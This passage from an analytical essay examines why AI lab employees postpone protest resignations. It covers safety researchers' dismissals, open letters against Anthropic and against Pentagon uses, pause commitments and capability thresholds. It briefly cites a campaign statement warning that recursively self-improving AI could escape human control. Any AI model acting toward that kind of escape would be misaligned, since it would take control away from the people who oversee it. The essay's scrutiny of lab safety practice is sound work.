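The pattern goes well beyond two people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of people inside the leading companies, who sounded increasingly "spooked and concerned". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned just before Coxon's resignation that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. So a researcher could share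 the critics' fears, say so in public and remain in good standing at work.

Sharing those fears protected employees less from criticism outside the industry. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. He thought Hubinger's candour made continuing the work look worse. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, was gentler on the staff and asked how to change the incentives that lead the companies down this path. Newport's reaction suggests that stigma can form against people who defer refusal, but he works outside the AI companies and his disapproval has little effect on their employees, to whom disapproval from close colleagues would matter more.

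### What it can cost to object

David Robinson, who also resigned from OpenAI's safety team that autumn, demanded that AI labs run like nuclear plants. Like Coxon's complaint, this demand was about how the companies work every day, not any single threshold being crossed.

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers who wanted to stay. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which was used in the July employees' statement. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment. By 1 October the dismissals were public and OpenAI had attributed them to mishandled information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

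The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company replied with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust but gave no further details.

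In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

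The two accounts conflict less than either side's tone suggests, because OpenAI may have enforced a real confidentiality rule against people who thought they were doing their jobs. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what those people shared and which policy it broke.

But the effect on their colleagues depends on what those colleagues believe. In the letter, the three wrote that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal, so that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is", and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The three had just lost their jobs and were not neutral witnesses, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear was. But if they are right, a published threshold is much less useful as a point at which to object. Someone has to tell outsiders that a model has crossed it, and the people best placed to do so are those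 who test models and talk to evaluators, as these three did.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If that is accurate, some people may have left Anthropic in protest without being able to explain why. Public resignations would then understate how much refusal there has been, and colleagues who stayed would have heard fewer reasons for leaving.

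The dismissals did prompt outsiders to press OpenAI to stay paused. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The legislators wanted a stricter condition for ending the training pause that OpenAI had started in September, which would have been harder to ask for if OpenAI had not already paused. OpenAI did not have to agree, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

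### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The contact addresses on it belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, signed it. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre describes itself as one member of the coalition. People often attribute the statement instead to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training. The institute publicised it, and its chair, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed.

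The signatories include two Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. They also include Connor Leahy; Geoffrey Irving, who defends unilateral pauses; Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name Beff Jezos for wanting AI to develop faster; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

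People with such different views could sign because the statement contains no demand that anyone stop building AI. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to amass power.

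The statement targets Anthropic as a company. It mentions employees only once, in a list with investors and the public, as people whom Anthropic courts with "safety branding". This makes them closer to victims of the branding than culprits, and the statement neither asks them to resign nor tells job-seekers to stay away. The signatories plainly disapprove of the work of racing towards recursive self-improvement, but they single out Anthropic for doing it under a safety label.

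Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) goes further. Tegmark calls Anthropic the "most guilty of all the AI companies", and Aguirre wants it to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too. The institute also quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the statement as posted. Anyone who knows the statement only through the institute could easily think the signatories asked for more than they did.

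Critics could accuse Anthropic of weakening its pledges because it had made them in writing. By late 2025 its safety framework had scored highest of the twelve in the SaferAI comparison, while no separate statement criticized xAI, which had removed its thresholds without explanation. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair for the pause commitment, because the company announced that change and explained it at length. Still, the statement shows that a company can attract disapproval by retreating from a promise. A competitor that does the same work but promises less avoids that disapproval.

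The critics made surprisingly little use of the threshold. Their statement does not mention that Anthropic had told investors eight days earlier that it had met its automated AI research threshold, which was the nearest thing to an official announcement that the danger they feared was arriving. The institute's page still quoted the filing of 2 November, when meeting the threshold was only a possibility. The Financial Times reported on the eve of the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item. If well-connected campaigners could miss the news for a week, so could the 100 employees in the example above, who each need to know that the others have heard.

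None of the signatories lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Employees who read the statement learn that many distinguished people distrust Anthropic, but not that any of their colleagues do.

### A line that staff did defend

Early in 2026, hundreds of employees at the rival companies Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They asked their own leaders to keep refusing to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had publicly defended the same limits.

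This is good evidence that a fixed point can help people object. But these limits are much simpler than a capability threshold. People can recognise mass surveillance without a benchmark, and the Pentagon was asking for permission at that moment, so the employees had a definite act to oppose. A letter about models that "plausibly" account for a doubling in the rate of progress would be harder to write. The limits also fit the theory that clear norms against harming people spread more easily than complicated ones.

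The signers were also asking their employers to keep refusing something, which is easier than asking them to give up work already under way. "Pacing the Frontier" attracted more signatures than most objections to AI work, including 394 from OpenAI according to Korbak and his co-authors, but it asked for tools for slowing AI development later.

### Whether people keep their own stopping points

The most direct test of whether employees are postponing refusal would be to ask them now what would make them resign, then check later whether they resigned if it happened. Surveys limited to how likely employees think AI is to cause extinction cannot show this, because someone can answer "more than 10 percent" and stay, as Hubinger shows.

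Joe Carlsmith came closest to publishing a stopping point before starting a job, but it was so general that others would have to ask him whether he had kept to it. Coxon's reported reasons do not include any condition he had set himself earlier. Hubinger named the danger he fears most, and his employer declared a threshold for it two months later, but in the replies quoted here he did not say what he would do when it came. All three chose to explain themselves in public. Others may have set a private limit and kept it, moved it or forgotten it.

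Attrition figures could help if they were detailed enough. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees normally loses 10 percent of them a year, or about 17 a month (again, the numbers are invented). If declaring a threshold met made another 20 people resign in the following month, departures would more than double, and anyone with the monthly figures would notice. If the same 20 left at various times over the next year, the annual total would rise from about 200 to 220, which could easily be chance. Anthropic could learn a good deal by comparing its monthly departures before and after 24 February 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment, and before and after 10 November, when it declared the threshold met. Exit interviews would help distinguish people who left in protest from people who had a better offer.

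A comparison between companies gives weak evidence that the promise held back refusal. Until Coxon left, Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations in protest, Nolan notes, and most of the criticism from departing staff was aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic also had the firmer promise to pause for most of that time. But much of the AI safety community had supported Anthropic since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, two years before it published a scaling policy. The policy can't have created that support, though it may have helped preserve it. Anthropic also attracted people who already believed in its approach, who would be slower to resign with or without a written threshold.

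Several other things keep frightened people in their jobs. Pay is one, and vesting rules may affect whether and when some people leave, but Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and many of these researchers could earn plenty elsewhere. Belief in the medical and economic benefits matters to some, although Carlsmith took his job while thinking those benefits did not justify the risk. Fear of rivals is the explanation best supported by employees' own words. Marks gave it as a reason companies keep building, Coxon described it as the theory that holds Anthropic together, and The Next Web concluded that nobody involved believes they can stop alone. People tend to give reporters their more respectable reasons, and few would say they stayed for the money. Still, fear of rivals can keep someone at work even if their company has promised nothing, so it probably explains more of the low rate of refusal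 than capability thresholds do. Thresholds may also contribute by making it easier to put off asking whether the race is worth joining.

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is a rough test of how much the written promise mattered. Anyone who had stayed because the company would pause unilaterally lost that reason in February 2026. Drake Thomas mourned the old policy but preferred the new one. More than six months later, Hubinger still described the danger as a future one, although Anthropic no longer promised to stop unilaterally before it arrived. The promise may have made postponing refusal easier to defend when it was new, but the people who had used it could evidently keep postponing refusal without it.
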